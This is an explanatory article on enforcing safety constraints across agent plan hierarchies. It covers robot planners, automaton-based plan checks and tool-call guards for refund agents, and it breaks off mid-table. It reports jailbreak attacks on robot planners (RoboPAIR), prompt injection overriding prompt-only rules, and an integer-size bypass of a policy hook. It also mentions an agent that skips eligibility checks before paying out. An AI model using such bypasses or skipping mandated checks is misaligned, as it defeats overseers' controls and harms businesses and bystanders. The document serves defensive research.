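# At which level of an agent's plan should safety constraints be enforced?

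## What is a plan hierarchy, and where in it can a safety constraint act?

A plan hierarchy is the set of levels through which a robot or software agent turns a goal into behaviour. The highest level is an abstract plan, a sequence of named steps such as "fill pot, heat pot" that leaves out geometry, timing and exact arguments. The next level consists of subgoals, the intermediate states the agent must reach on its way to the goal. The lowest level consists of low-level actions, which are motor commands in a robot and tool calls in a software agent. A tool call is a language model's request to run a function, such as a database lookup or a payment, with particular arguments. A safety constraint is a rule that the agent's behaviour must not break. Engineers can enforce it at any level by blocking or changing a plan or action that would break it.

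The arrangement is older than language models. Until the mid-1980s, the dominant design for autonomous robots was "sense-plan-act", in which the robot built a model of the world, computed a plan, and carried it out. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) describes two weaknesses of this design. The world could change while the planner was still computing, and if a step had an unexpected outcome, the robot carried out the remaining steps even though they no longer fit the situation. Researchers ended up chasing their robots to press the emergency stop. Around 1990, at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at a similar remedy, which combined a slow planner, a fast feedback controller, and a sequencer between them that selects which behaviour the controller runs. Gat explains why there are three layers by what each one stores. The planner stores predictions about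 the future, the sequencer stores memories of the past, and the controller should store almost nothing, because stored information can stop matching the world.

### A pot of soup and a refund

Suppose someone asks a household robot to make soup. Its abstract plan might be to chop the vegetables, fill the pot, place the pot on the stove, heat it, add the vegetables and turn off the stove. One subgoal is to have the filled pot on the stove. To reach it, the robot has to grasp the pot, carry it level and set it down. The low-level actions are the joint commands that move the arm. A refinement of a higher-level step is a concrete sequence of lower-level steps that carries it out. "Place the pot on the stove" has many refinements because the arm can take different paths. The trace of an execution is the sequence of states and actions it produces.

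*Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how much an abstract plan leaves open. A robot has to put a pot on a burner, and its plan has four steps: move with an empty hand, pick up the pot, move while holding it, and place it. The plan leaves blanks for three robot configurations, two paths, a grasp, and the pot's starting and final positions. The planner must fill these with compatible values. If a kettle is on the burner, no such values exist, and the robot needs a different abstract plan in which it moves the kettle first. The paper places the choice of grasps and positions at an intermediate level between task planning and motion planning, where subgoals also belong.

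The software counterpart is a customer-service agent handling, for example, a refund request for a lamp that arrived broken. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk of this kind, with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy for the item and confirms eligibility. It then refunds exactly the authorised amount, or passes the case on if the order is not eligible, and replies. Those steps are the abstract plan. "Customer identified" and "eligibility confirmed" are subgoals. The low-level actions are tool calls, such as `issue_refund` for a given order and amount. In Mohammadi's environment, `issue_refund` pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real payments service would.

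| | Abstract plan | Subgoals | Low-level actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup robot | fill pot, place pot on stove, heat pot | "pot on stove, filled" | joint commands |
| Refund agent | identify customer, check eligibility, refund | "customer identified" | `issue_refund` with order and amount |
| Information available | the request and the order of the steps | the situation as last observed, and progress so far | joint angles, distances and forces; exact arguments |
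| Usual pace | once per task, and again if the plan fails | every few seconds | many times a second in a robot; once per call in software |
| What a check can still prevent | the whole task, or any step in it | the next step, or a bad way of doing it | this motion or this call |

The last row concerns timing. A check on the abstract plan runs before the agent has acted, so the agent can still drop the task or reorder its steps. By the time a check on a tool call runs, earlier calls may have already sent emails or moved money.

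Real systems follow these rates only loosely. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. In one three-layer navigation system, a planner picks a target point in the camera image twice a second, a learned policy turns it into waypoints 30 times a second, and a controller tracks them. Helix pairs a vision-language model running at 7–9 Hz with a policy running at 200 Hz. Hi Robot issues a subtask in words about once a second, or whenever a user interrupts. Because the upper layer is slower, its output is somewhat out of date when the lower layer uses it, and so is any safety verdict based on it.

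The form of the messages between layers matters as much as their frequency. Hi Robot's subtasks are sentences, which a separate program can read and check. Helix instead passes down a single vector of numbers internal to the model. Qin and colleagues note that such vectors carry more information but are opaque to monitoring. A robot can therefore have a middle level where no one can write a usable constraint.

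Some robots have no fixed planning levels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can generate commands for a robot's hand directly from camera images, without training for the task. Qin and colleagues report that its success rate averaged 22.48% over 42 simulated tasks, compared with 19.34% for the best trained robot policy they list. *RoboMATCH* (2026) points out that designers cannot divide the timing of decisions into fixed layers in advance when one general model outputs actions directly. The model's output may still imply a plan and subgoals, but there may be nowhere between them to insert a check.

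### Why the level matters

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes how robotics customarily divides safety constraints among levels of planning and control. Task planners rule out forbidden goals and unsafe sequences of tasks, motion planners enforce feasibility and resource limits, and controllers avoid collisions and keep the machine stable. This division works well enough for many constraints, but those that concern both the meaning of a task and the details of its execution are hard to assign, because no single level represents both.

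At the lowest level of a plan, an individual tool call does not show the purpose of the action. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool called `send_money`. The same call, with identical arguments, can be right if the user has asked the agent to refund "the person who sent me money last week" but theft if the user has asked for a summary of the inbox.

The top level of a plan leaves out details. A plan to list the transactions and then send the money names neither recipient nor amount, because the agent learns both only by reading the transaction history. A rule that permits only those two tools would therefore allow a payment of any size to any account. Similarly, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) observes that a robot's symbolic plan can establish that picking comes before placing without settling where the robot stands or which grasp it uses. A planner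 may also reduce a cluttered counter to the single fact that the pot is "reachable". Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that such a planner can produce symbolically faultless sequences that the motion planner repeatedly rejects.

Software agents have the same split. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares places to put a guard. A guard next to the model has the tool's name and arguments, but may not have the state of the record that the call will change. A guard in the orchestrator, the program that runs the agent's workflow, has the task, the current step and the trace, but is tied to one framework. A wrapper around a single tool has that tool's arguments, but no information about hidden side effects.

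A check on a low-level action can use facts that the agent established while reaching earlier subgoals. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps a ledger of everything the agent's lookups have returned, and checks against it each call that would change a record. In the retail version, the order must belong to the authenticated customer, and the refund must go to a payment method that appears in the records. If a rule needs evidence that the ledger lacks, the check sends the call back for revision.

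### Five forms of constraint

The information needed to check a constraint depends on the constraint's form. *SafeMind* (2025), which presents a safety benchmark for language-model agents that act in physical settings, defines three types of constraint over a sequence of actions and the states they lead to.

A *factual* constraint is a condition that must always hold. If φ is the condition and s_t the state at step t, the sequence is safe when φ(s_t) is true for every t. For the soup robot, one such condition is that the burner is never on under an empty pot.

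A *causal* constraint, written p ≺ q, requires action p to come before action q. *SafeMind's* example is releasing the pressure in a pressure cooker before opening it. The refund agent must likewise authenticate the customer before it reads the order details. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses nearly the same rule as an illustration but calls it "temporal", a term *SafeMind* reserves for time windows. Taken literally, the definition compares the positions of two actions, so it is undefined for a sequence in which q never happens. The sensible reading is that p must come first if q happens.

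A rule against a hazard can often be written either as an order between steps or as a condition that must always hold. "Fill the pot before heating it" is an order, and anyone can check it by reading the abstract plan. Checking the condition "The burner is never on under an empty pot" requires a sensor or an estimate of the water level. A robot can follow the order and still violate the condition if the soup boils dry.

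A *temporal* constraint requires an action to happen within a set time, such as turning off the stove within two steps. *SafeMind* measures that time in steps of the action sequence. Two steps of an abstract plan might take ten seconds or half an hour, so a limit in minutes requires a level of the plan that tracks elapsed time.

Two further forms of constraint matter for agents that handle money and records. The first limits a running total. Suppose the shop allows its agent to pay out at most 500 euros a day. If c(a_i) is the amount paid by action a_i, then the sum of c(a_1) to c(a_t) must stay at or below 500 at every step t of that day. The agent can make ten refunds of 50 euros but not an eleventh, even though the eleventh call looks just like the others. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) gives a typical rule from software practice, a limit of three calls a minute. An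 engineer can rewrite a limit on a total as a condition that must always hold by making the sum part of the state, but some component then has to keep the count.

The other is a limit on where data may flow. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates this from access control because it governs what happens to data after the agent has been allowed to read it. The refund agent needs such a limit. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the customer's record contains a "critical" risk level, a watchlist flag and internal notes about past refunds. The agent has to read these, since they rule out a refund, but it must not reveal them to the customer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the general rule that a call may send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it. To apply this rule,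 the system must label data and keep the labels attached as the agent combines and rewrites what it has read.

Constraints on order, windows, totals and data flows are history-dependent, because whether they allow an action depends on what happened earlier in the trace. A condition that must always hold can be checked from the current state alone, if the sensors or records reveal that state.

### Writing, checking and stopping

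"The level at which a constraint acts" can mean the level at which it is written, checked, or used to stop the agent. For example, a shop manager writes "refund only eligible orders" in terms of the task, a program may check that rule against each tool call, and a gateway in front of the payments service may halt the payment.

*Sapien*, the system of Tiffany and colleagues, separates the three deliberately. A language model writes a policy once per task, from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. A separate component then checks every proposed call against that policy and the results of earlier calls. When it refuses a call, it tells the agent, which can try another way. The policy thus originates at the level of the task and takes effect at the level of the call. Some robots work similarly. In CORE, one of the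 systems that Qin and colleagues survey, the constraints come from an interpretation of the scene, and a safety filter enforces them in the controller. (A safety filter checks each proposed motor command and replaces it if it would lead out of the safe set.)

How firmly a rule is enforced tends to depend on who wrote it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in commercial products. Five rely on the model to comply with a rule in its prompt, and nothing outside the model checks that it does. Rules written by end users mostly end up in the prompt, whereas developers' rules reach deterministic engines. An attacker can override a rule that exists only in the prompt by hiding an instruction in a web page.

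Checks also commonly run without stopping the agent, often by design. A monitor reads the trace as it grows and reports when the agent has broken a constraint or is about to. Ramnauth and colleagues stress the difference between detecting a violation and preventing one. A classifier can identify a violation, but prevention needs a further rule that limits which actions the agent may take. A component that intercepts a call does not have to refuse it. In the scheme of *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), it can also ask a person for approval or alter the arguments before the call runs.

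Shaw tested how well the three stay together in Oathpost, a control system Shaw designed. An operator writes one policy and one decision service evaluates every call, but four kinds of interception point enforce the decision: a wrapper inside the agent's program, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. All four act on single tool calls, the lowest level of the hierarchy, but they receive different information. For example, the wrapper receives the call's arguments without its network destination, while the proxy receives the destination without a description of the tool.

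Each interception point gave the same verdict as the wrapper on every test case it could carry, across 1,865 comparisons per run, with one exception. If an argument contained an integer of 2^53 or more (about nine quadrillion), the hook did not call the decision service. Sessions configured to refuse calls without a verdict did refuse them, but recorded no decision. In sessions configured to allow such calls, which is Oathpost's default even for rules in "enforce" mode, the hook did not stop the call and only incremented a counter. An agent could therefore bypass the policy by including one such integer in an argument, even though the policy and the decision service were both correct.

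## What does checking the abstract plan catch, and what does it miss?

A program can check an abstract plan before any motor turns or any tool call goes out, while the agent can still drop the task with nothing to undo. Robotics researchers have developed a precise form of this check. Someone writes the constraint as a formula, software converts the formula into an automaton, and the automaton reads the sequence of states that the plan should produce.

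### From a rule to a verdict

The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". In *DeepDFA* (2026), Gφ means that φ holds at every step, Fφ means that it holds at some step, and Xφ means that it holds at the next step. The formula φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before that. The formula φ R ψ ("release") is shorthand for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ).

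Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end. Plans end, so planning researchers often use LTLf, a variant for finite traces. The two share a syntax, but *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) warns that the same formula can have very different meanings in each. For example, GF(burner off) requires the burner to be off again and again over an endless run, but over a finite plan it requires only that the burner be off in the last state.

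Planning programs also use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) proposed adding constraints on the course of a plan, some strict and some only preferred. One of these is "sometime-before", which *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) writes as SometimeBefore(φ, ψ). It holds for the states s_0 to s_n if, whenever φ is true in a state s_i, ψ is true in some earlier state s_j. The later condition, φ, is written first.

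The rule "never heat the pot before it is filled" is then SometimeBefore(heating, filled). In LTLf, the same rule is filled R ¬heating, or equivalently ¬(¬filled U heating), meaning that the burner never comes on unless the pot was full at some earlier step. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* points out that, more generally, PDDL3's constraints on states correspond to a class of LTLf formulas.

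A more obvious translation, ¬heating U filled, is slightly wrong because "until" requires the pot to be filled eventually. A plan that only chops vegetables would fail the check because it never fills the pot.

Every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, a known result restated in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (2024). The automaton for the pot rule needs three internal states. It starts in "waiting" and stays there until it reads a kitchen state in which the burner is on or the pot is full. If the burner is on, it moves to "violated". If the pot is full and the burner is off, it moves to "cleared". It never leaves "violated" or "cleared", and it accepts any plan that leaves it in "waiting" or "cleared".

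| | Good plan | Automaton | Bad plan | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | pot empty, burner off | waiting | pot empty, burner off | waiting |
| Step 1 | fill pot | cleared | place pot on stove | waiting |
| Step 2 | place pot on stove | cleared | heat pot | violated |
| Step 3 | heat pot | cleared | fill pot | violated |
| Verdict | accept | | reject, because of step 2 | |

The automaton enforces only the order, so it accepts "fill pot, drain pot, heat pot". To reject that plan, the rule must require the pot to be full whenever it is being heated, G(heating → filled). The check also relies on a prediction, because the program marks the pot as full when the description of "fill pot" lists that effect, without confirmation from a sensor.

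Checking a plan with the automaton takes one transition per step, whereas finding a plan can take a very long search. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two conventional planners 48 block-stacking problems of increasing size, with five minutes per problem. One planner solved 22 and the other 13, while the language model GPT-5.2 solved all 48. This favours having a language model propose the plan and a small program check it.

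### The Safety Chip and what followed

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. A user states the constraints in English, a language model translates each into linear temporal logic (LTL), and a human expert verifies the formulas. The system joins the formulas with "and" and builds one automaton, which it updates with each action the agent proposes. If an action would break a constraint, the system blocks it and a language model explains why, so the agent can choose again.

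Yang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4 in a simulated home, with one to five constraints per task. When they put the constraints in the prompt, the agent obeyed them in 56% of runs. With the Safety Chip and expert-verified formulas, it obeyed them in every run and completed 98% of the tasks. They also tried two tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten constraints each. The prompted agent's safety rate fell to zero once there were more than five constraints, while the Safety Chip's stayed at 100%. The robot trials assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failure, so the 100% rate applies only to the planning logic.

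The model in those tests dates from 2023, and later systems have changed the design in several ways. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) checks the complete plan instead of approving one step at a time, because a series of permitted steps can lead the agent into a state from which it cannot reach the goal. If the plan fails, the program identifies the offending step and the broken rule, and the language model writes a new plan from scratch. SafePilot's guarantee covers only the plans it outputs, and after a set number of failures it reports that it has no plan.

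*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) checks the plan as a language model writes it. The model chooses each word by assigning probabilities to the candidates. In one example, it is choosing the next destination and gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. The automaton shows that no permitted plan can continue from A, so SELP sets A's probability to zero and rescales the rest, which makes B the most likely choice at 0.76.

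SELP satisfied the full specification in 95.2% of drone-navigation tasks and 93.6% of tabletop tasks, compared with 84.4% and 73.2% for the Safety Chip. Without the automaton's intervention, SELP's rates dropped to 80.8% and 69.6%. Wu and colleagues counted running out of time as a safety failure, so even an exhaustive search that returns only compliant plans scored 84.6% and 74.0%. Some of SELP's lead over the Safety Chip may therefore reflect speed, since SELP needed about 6 seconds per drone plan and the Safety Chip needed 28.

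Both systems need someone to state the constraints for each task. RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), starts from general rules instead. The experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. RoboGuard also receives a list of the robot's commands and a map of the regions and objects around it. It combines the commands and the map into propositions, so a robot that can drive to two regions has the propositions goto(region_1) and goto(region_2).

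A language model then takes each rule in turn, writes down what the rule requires in this scene, and produces a formula. If the map contains a person, the rule against harm becomes G¬goto(person_1). This model does not receive the user's request, so that a malicious user cannot influence the formulas. RoboGuard combines the formulas, builds the automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. It passes an accepted plan on unchanged and replaces a rejected one with behaviour that satisfies the safety formula.

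Ravichandran and colleagues attacked the system with RoboPAIR, which uses a language model to keep rewriting a harmful request until the robot's planner complies. They tested ten phrasings of each of seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, in three simulated environments. The unguarded robot accepted unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials, and RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%. Against an attacker who could inspect the guard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard cut the success rate of the same kind of attack from 100% to zero.

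In a later, harsher test, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026, *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*) generated new attacks for the same behaviours and found a rate of 5.7%. The rate rose to 10% when the attacker had access to RoboGuard's formulas. It was also 10% without that access when the newer but lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced GPT-4o.

### Training the planner on the constraints

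A check has fewer plans to reject if the planner rarely proposes forbidden ones. In SafeGen-LLM, Fan and colleagues trained small language models to avoid such plans. They wrote PDDL3 constraints for four kinds of planning problem, such as a rule against placing any block on a fragile one. The models first learned to imitate solutions that a conventional planner had produced and a validation program had confirmed. They then proposed their own plans and were rewarded based on the validator's results. The best model, with 14 billion parameters, reached an average success rate of 95.5%, and between 0% and 2% of its plans in each domain broke a safety constraint.

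*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition on the training problems. It keeps a problem only if the constraint rules out the planner's original solution but leaves another one available. When Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on plans made without constraints, 80% of its plans that reached the goal broke a constraint. That share was 0.8% after training on the selected problems, and 5.4% when the constraint changed the solution in only half of the training problems. A model evidently learns more from imitating safe plans when the constraint changed the plan.

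After both training stages, SLoSa's models succeeded on 70.5% to 76.0% of test problems, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison understates what the larger models can do, because the test did not let any model write out intermediate reasoning. Most of the larger models' failed plans included an action whose preconditions did not hold, and the verifier stops at the first fault, so it never tested those plans for safety. Their low scores therefore do not mean that they ignored the safety constraints.

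Training changes how often a planner proposes an unsafe plan but does not block one, so Fan and colleagues also ran their trained model inside SafePilot. SafePilot's checker can reject bad plans but relies on the planner for a good one. Average success rose to 97.5%, with 1.16 attempts per problem. Before training, the same model reached only 25% inside SafePilot, with 4.13 attempts per problem.

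### What the check catches

Steps in the wrong order are the clearest example of what checking the abstract plan catches, and these errors can have physical consequences. Fan and colleagues gave a desktop robot arm two plans for the same stacking task. One violated a constraint on the order of two stacking steps, and the blocks collided. The other followed the constraint, and the arm finished without a collision.

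A check on the plan can also reject an entire task. One of RoboGuard's test requests is to find the most harmful place to detonate a bomb. The robot would drive there using ordinary motor commands that a collision filter would allow. When Yang and colleagues gave Spot three tasks that contradicted its constraints, the Safety Chip aborted them before the robot entered any unsafe state. Agents that had the constraints only in their prompts tried to finish the tasks and violated the constraints.

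How much a check can take a task's purpose into account depends on the component that judges the plan. An automaton cannot consider purpose at all. The formula G¬goto(person_1) stops a robot from going to someone, whether it would ram them or bring them soup. Ravichandran and colleagues report that RoboGuard allowed every harmless task, but those ten tasks involved finding objects and inspecting safe areas, so they did not test conflicts between a rule and a harmless purpose.

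Taheri and colleagues use language models as judges instead. Their system, RuleGraph, splits an instruction into parts and judges each in the context of the whole, looking for parts that are harmless alone but hazardous together. It then plans only for the legitimate parts. They tested it on 97 long instructions, most of which contained one harmful step hidden among ordinary chores. RuleGraph handled 83.5% correctly and carried out none of the attacks. RoboGuard, which accepts or rejects a plan as a whole, handled 16.5% correctly and let 9.3% of the attacks through. However, a language model's judgement comes with no proof that it is correct, and zero successful attacks in 97 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

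### Distance, force and time

An abstract plan omits much of what makes a motion dangerous. The proposition "filled" is true of a pot holding a cup of water and of one full to the brim, but only the full one will spill when the arm accelerates. The plan also omits duration, because the operator X refers to the next step and steps have no fixed length.

Ravichandran and colleagues note that LTL may be the wrong language where continuous dynamics are critical to safety, and suggest that RoboGuard could use another. In SafePilot, Xu and colleagues add first-order logic, which can describe the properties of objects and relations between them, because LTL expresses rules about distances to obstacles poorly. In their block-stacking example, this lets the program reject a plan that stacks block 5 on block 3 while block 2 is still on block 3. But a richer logic can only use quantities that appear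 in the plan. If the plan does not specify the arm's path, no formula can establish how close the arm will pass to someone's hand. That check has to wait until a motion planner has chosen the path.

### Wrong formulas and missing rules

An automaton enforces its formula even when the formula doesn't express the intended constraint. In the Safety Chip tests, skipping the expert's review lowered the safety rate from 100% to 84% in one set of tasks and to 94% in the other. In RoboGuard, removing the written reasoning that precedes each formula raised the rate of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when the model's output was also sampled more randomly. The automaton worked correctly throughout, so the extra failures came from bad formulas.

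Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in their experiments to an error of this kind. In one case, the user asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote G¬switchoff(oven), which forbids turning the oven off. In another, the formula prohibited switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not unplugging it, which also disables it.

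Some errors are harder to notice. Ravichandran and colleagues present the formula G(goto(doorway_1) → F¬goto(doorway_1)) as an example of good output, and explain that it requires a robot entering the doorway to leave immediately. But the operator F only requires ¬goto(doorway_1) to be true at some later step, and it is true of every command other than driving to the doorway. A robot could therefore satisfy the formula by driving to the doorway and inspecting a chair from there, while still blocking the way.

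Expert review is one remedy. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that even experts find it easier to verify an LTL formula than to write one. Review works for constraints that stay the same from day to day, but it is less practical for RoboGuard, which generates new formulas as its map changes.

SELP uses voting instead. It has a language model paraphrase each command 20 times, generates ten formulas from each paraphrase, groups the logically equivalent formulas and takes the largest group. On the drone tasks, this raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0%. If the errors in the 200 formulas were independent, a majority would almost never be wrong at 88.4% accuracy. But 2% of the results are still wrong, which suggests that the model repeatedly makes the same mistake on some commands, and more votes will not correct that.

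Voting also cannot supply a rule that nobody wrote down or selected. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a library of 93 safety rules for tabletop tasks and trained a model to pick those that apply to a given scene. In new scenes, the model found only 37.5% of the applicable rules and selected exactly the right set for only 2.7% of the tasks. Choosing rules by similarity of wording found 24.3% of the applicable rules.

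The remedy is a second model, the Safety Inspector, which checks the image, the selected rules and the finished plan together. It can add missing rules and send the plan back, and after three failed inspections the robot calls for human help. The Inspector's verdicts were correct in 90.0% to 97.7% of cases, depending on the underlying model. This makes it a useful check, but some unsafe plans will still pass.

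### When the scene changes after approval

A checker's verdict on a plan depends on its description of the world at the time. Ravichandran and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot told to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contains no people, so RoboGuard has nothing to forbid and approves a plan to explore. Once the robot's sensors detect a person and add them to the map, RoboGuard generates a formula that forbids approaching them. It then blocks the next plan, which would have sent the robot to the person.

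Re-checking each new plan against an updated map handles this case because the danger arose from a new plan. It offers less protection when the plan stays the same. Suppose RoboGuard approves a drive down an empty corridor and a child steps out when the robot is halfway along. If nothing prompts the planner to replan, the earlier approval stands, and a faster, lower-level component has to stop the robot.

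Re-checking also does not help if the map is wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues list this among RoboGuard's main limitations, since robot perception is noisy and open to attack. They leave the problem to separate safeguards for perception.

### The approved plan and the executed plan

Xu and colleagues measured how often approved plans succeed in execution by running SLoSa on a desktop robot arm that stacks blocks. Over 30 trials, the verifier accepted 19 plans and rejected 11. The arm attempted only the accepted plans and completed 14. The other five satisfied their encoded constraints but failed because the arm placed a block too inaccurately for the stack to stand, or because the stack extended beyond the arm's reach. These failures only left a task unfinished, but an equally inaccurate arm carrying a pot of hot soup could spill it on someone while following a plan that had passed every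 check. The theory of refinement addresses whether a verdict on an abstract step carries over to the motions that implement it.

A software agent can depart from its plan without any mechanical fault. Suppose the refund agent submits the plan "identify customer, check eligibility, refund", and a checker approves it. The language model still generates each tool call separately, and it may skip the eligibility check if the customer insists. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, `issue_refund` would pay out anyway. Approving the plan doesn't constrain the agent unless some component compares its tool calls with the plan.

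One answer is to keep the automaton running during execution and feed it what has happened so far instead of what the plan predicted. The Safety Chip does this by updating its propositions as the robot acts and testing each new action before allowing it. If a planned step never took place, the automaton stays in "waiting" and blocks the command to heat the pot. This requires reliable information about the current state. Yang and colleagues took it from the simulator in their virtual home, and their guarantee assumes that every proposition is always reported correctly.

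## When does a safe abstract plan stay safe once it is turned into actions?

A checker approves an abstract plan as a list of named steps, but the robot carries out one particular refinement of each step. Planning researchers have studied how abstract plans relate to their refinements since the 1970s. They mainly wanted to make planning faster, so most of their results concern whether a refinement exists and reaches the goal. Only some of these results also guarantee that the actions are safe if the abstract plan is.

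### Planning first, details later

*The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) describes ABSTRIPS (Sacerdoti, 1974), an early system for planning at several levels. ABSTRIPS ranks the preconditions of actions by importance and at first ignores the less important ones. Once it has a plan, it restores the ignored preconditions level by level and adds actions to satisfy them.

*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1994) gives the example of a robot that must go from one room to another through a closed door and leave the door closed. At the abstract level, where the planner ignores whether doors are open, the only step is to go to the other room. The refined plan is to open the door, go through and close it.

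The planner can refine every abstract plan in this small world because the robot can open any door. Bacchus and Yang named this condition in *The Downward Refinement Property* (1991). A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a concrete solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one without changing the abstract plan.

Downward refinement fails when a condition that the abstract plan ignores can block a step. If a room has two doors and one is locked with no key, a plan that uses the locked door can't be turned into actions, even though the other door would work. Such conditions are common in robotics. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, point out that which objects obstruct a pickup depends on the position of the robot's base, the shapes of the arm and the object, the grasp, and the arm's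 path. An abstract plan usually omits all of these. Helmert concludes that planners can rarely guarantee downward refinement in real domains.

Longer plans are less likely to refine without backtracking. If each step has a 95% chance of having a workable refinement, independently of the others, a 10-step plan has about a 60% chance of refining without backtracking (0.95^10) and a 20-step plan about a 36% chance (0.95^20). For a 20-step plan to have a 90% chance, each step would need about 99.5%. Real steps are not independent, however. A robot parked too far from the counter fails at every grasp there, which concentrates failures in fewer plans. A grasp that works for picking up the pot but prevents the robot from setting it down spreads them across more plans.

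Bacchus and Yang assign the probability to a whole plan instead of a step, with p as the chance that a solution at one level has a refinement at the next. Search takes little computation when p is 1 or very low, since at very low p dead ends show up quickly. It takes the most in between, where many abstract plans are dead ends but detecting this takes a lot of work. In their experiments, planning with a hierarchy was sometimes slower than planning without one when many abstract plans had no refinement.

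They also found that search is usually faster when the refinements most likely to fail come near the top of the hierarchy, because the planner then discards an unworkable plan before filling in its details. By the same reasoning, engineers should represent the safety constraints that most often rule out a plan as high in the hierarchy as they can.

### Facts that refinement leaves unchanged

*Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) studied a different property, ordered monotonicity. A hierarchy has this property if no refinement of any abstract plan changes the facts that the plan established. For example, if the abstract plan fills the pot and then carries it to the stove, the refinement cannot insert a step that empties the pot. The property does not guarantee that a refinement exists.

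Knoblock's program ALPINE builds such hierarchies automatically. It sorts facts into levels so that achieving a lower-level fact never disturbs a higher-level one, and the sorting depends on the problem. If a robot only has to move boxes between rooms, ALPINE can leave the doors to a lower level, since the robot can open them as needed. If the goal includes an open or closed door, the robot may have to plan a path to that door, so ALPINE can no longer leave doors to a lower level. ALPINE takes the actions, the initial state and the goal as input, but not rules about what happens on the way, such as "keep the nursery door closed". To enforce such a rule in the abstract plan, an engineer would have to make sure that doors stay in it.

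Ordered monotonicity is useful for safety because it applies to every refinement. The rule "fill the pot before heating it" mentions only facts in the abstract plan. If no inserted step can change those facts, either every refinement satisfies the rule or none does. This doesn't hold for rules that use the LTL operator X, "at the next step", because inserting steps changes which step comes next.

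The guarantee also depends on how accurately the actions are described. If the description of "carry pot" omits spilling, the pot can arrive half empty even if the hierarchy is ordered monotonic.

### One refinement or all of them

Suppose a robot has to carry a pot of hot soup to the table and can take any of three routes. Two run along the walls, and one passes within reach of a child sitting on the floor. An engineer can show that the plan can reach its goal by finding one route that works, but finding one safe route does not show that the plan is safe, because the robot may take the route past the child.

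In symbols, let Ref(a) be the set of refinements of an abstract plan a:

- The plan can reach its goal if *some* r in Ref(a) reaches the goal.
- The plan is safe if *every* r in Ref(a) that the executor might choose satisfies the constraint.

Downward refinement guarantees only that some refinement of the abstract plan reaches the goal. It follows from the definitions that this is too weak to guarantee safety. In the example of the robot with the closed door, the hierarchy has the downward refinement property. Checking the abstract plan against a rule that the door must stay closed reveals no violation, because the plan does not mention doors, but every refinement breaks the rule by opening the door.

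Which routes the robot "might choose" depends on the component that picks the route. If the motion planner rejects any path near the child, only the two safe routes remain. If it only minimises distance and the route past the child is the shortest, the robot passes the child every time. If it picks one of the three routes at random, the robot passes the child on one trip in three on average, and the chance of this happening at least once in five trips is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%.

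An engineer therefore has to prove that all the refinements are safe, restrict the executor to those that are, or check the chosen refinement before it runs. The last option needs the geometry, so it cannot be done at the level of the abstract plan. The first two options require a description of everything that a step's refinements can do.

### Bounding the outcomes of a step

Angelic semantics, which Marthi, Russell and Wolfe introduced in 2007, represents a high-level step by the set of states that its refinements can reach. Srivastava and colleagues explain that under "angelic" choice the agent picks an implementation that gives the outcome it wants, whereas under "demonic" choice the environment picks the outcome and the agent must plan for every possible outcome.

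Computing the exact set of reachable states is often too hard, so the planner bounds it with two simpler sets. The smaller set, L, contains only states that some refinement can reach. The larger set, U, contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones.

| | Using the smaller set L | Using the larger set U |
|---|---|---|
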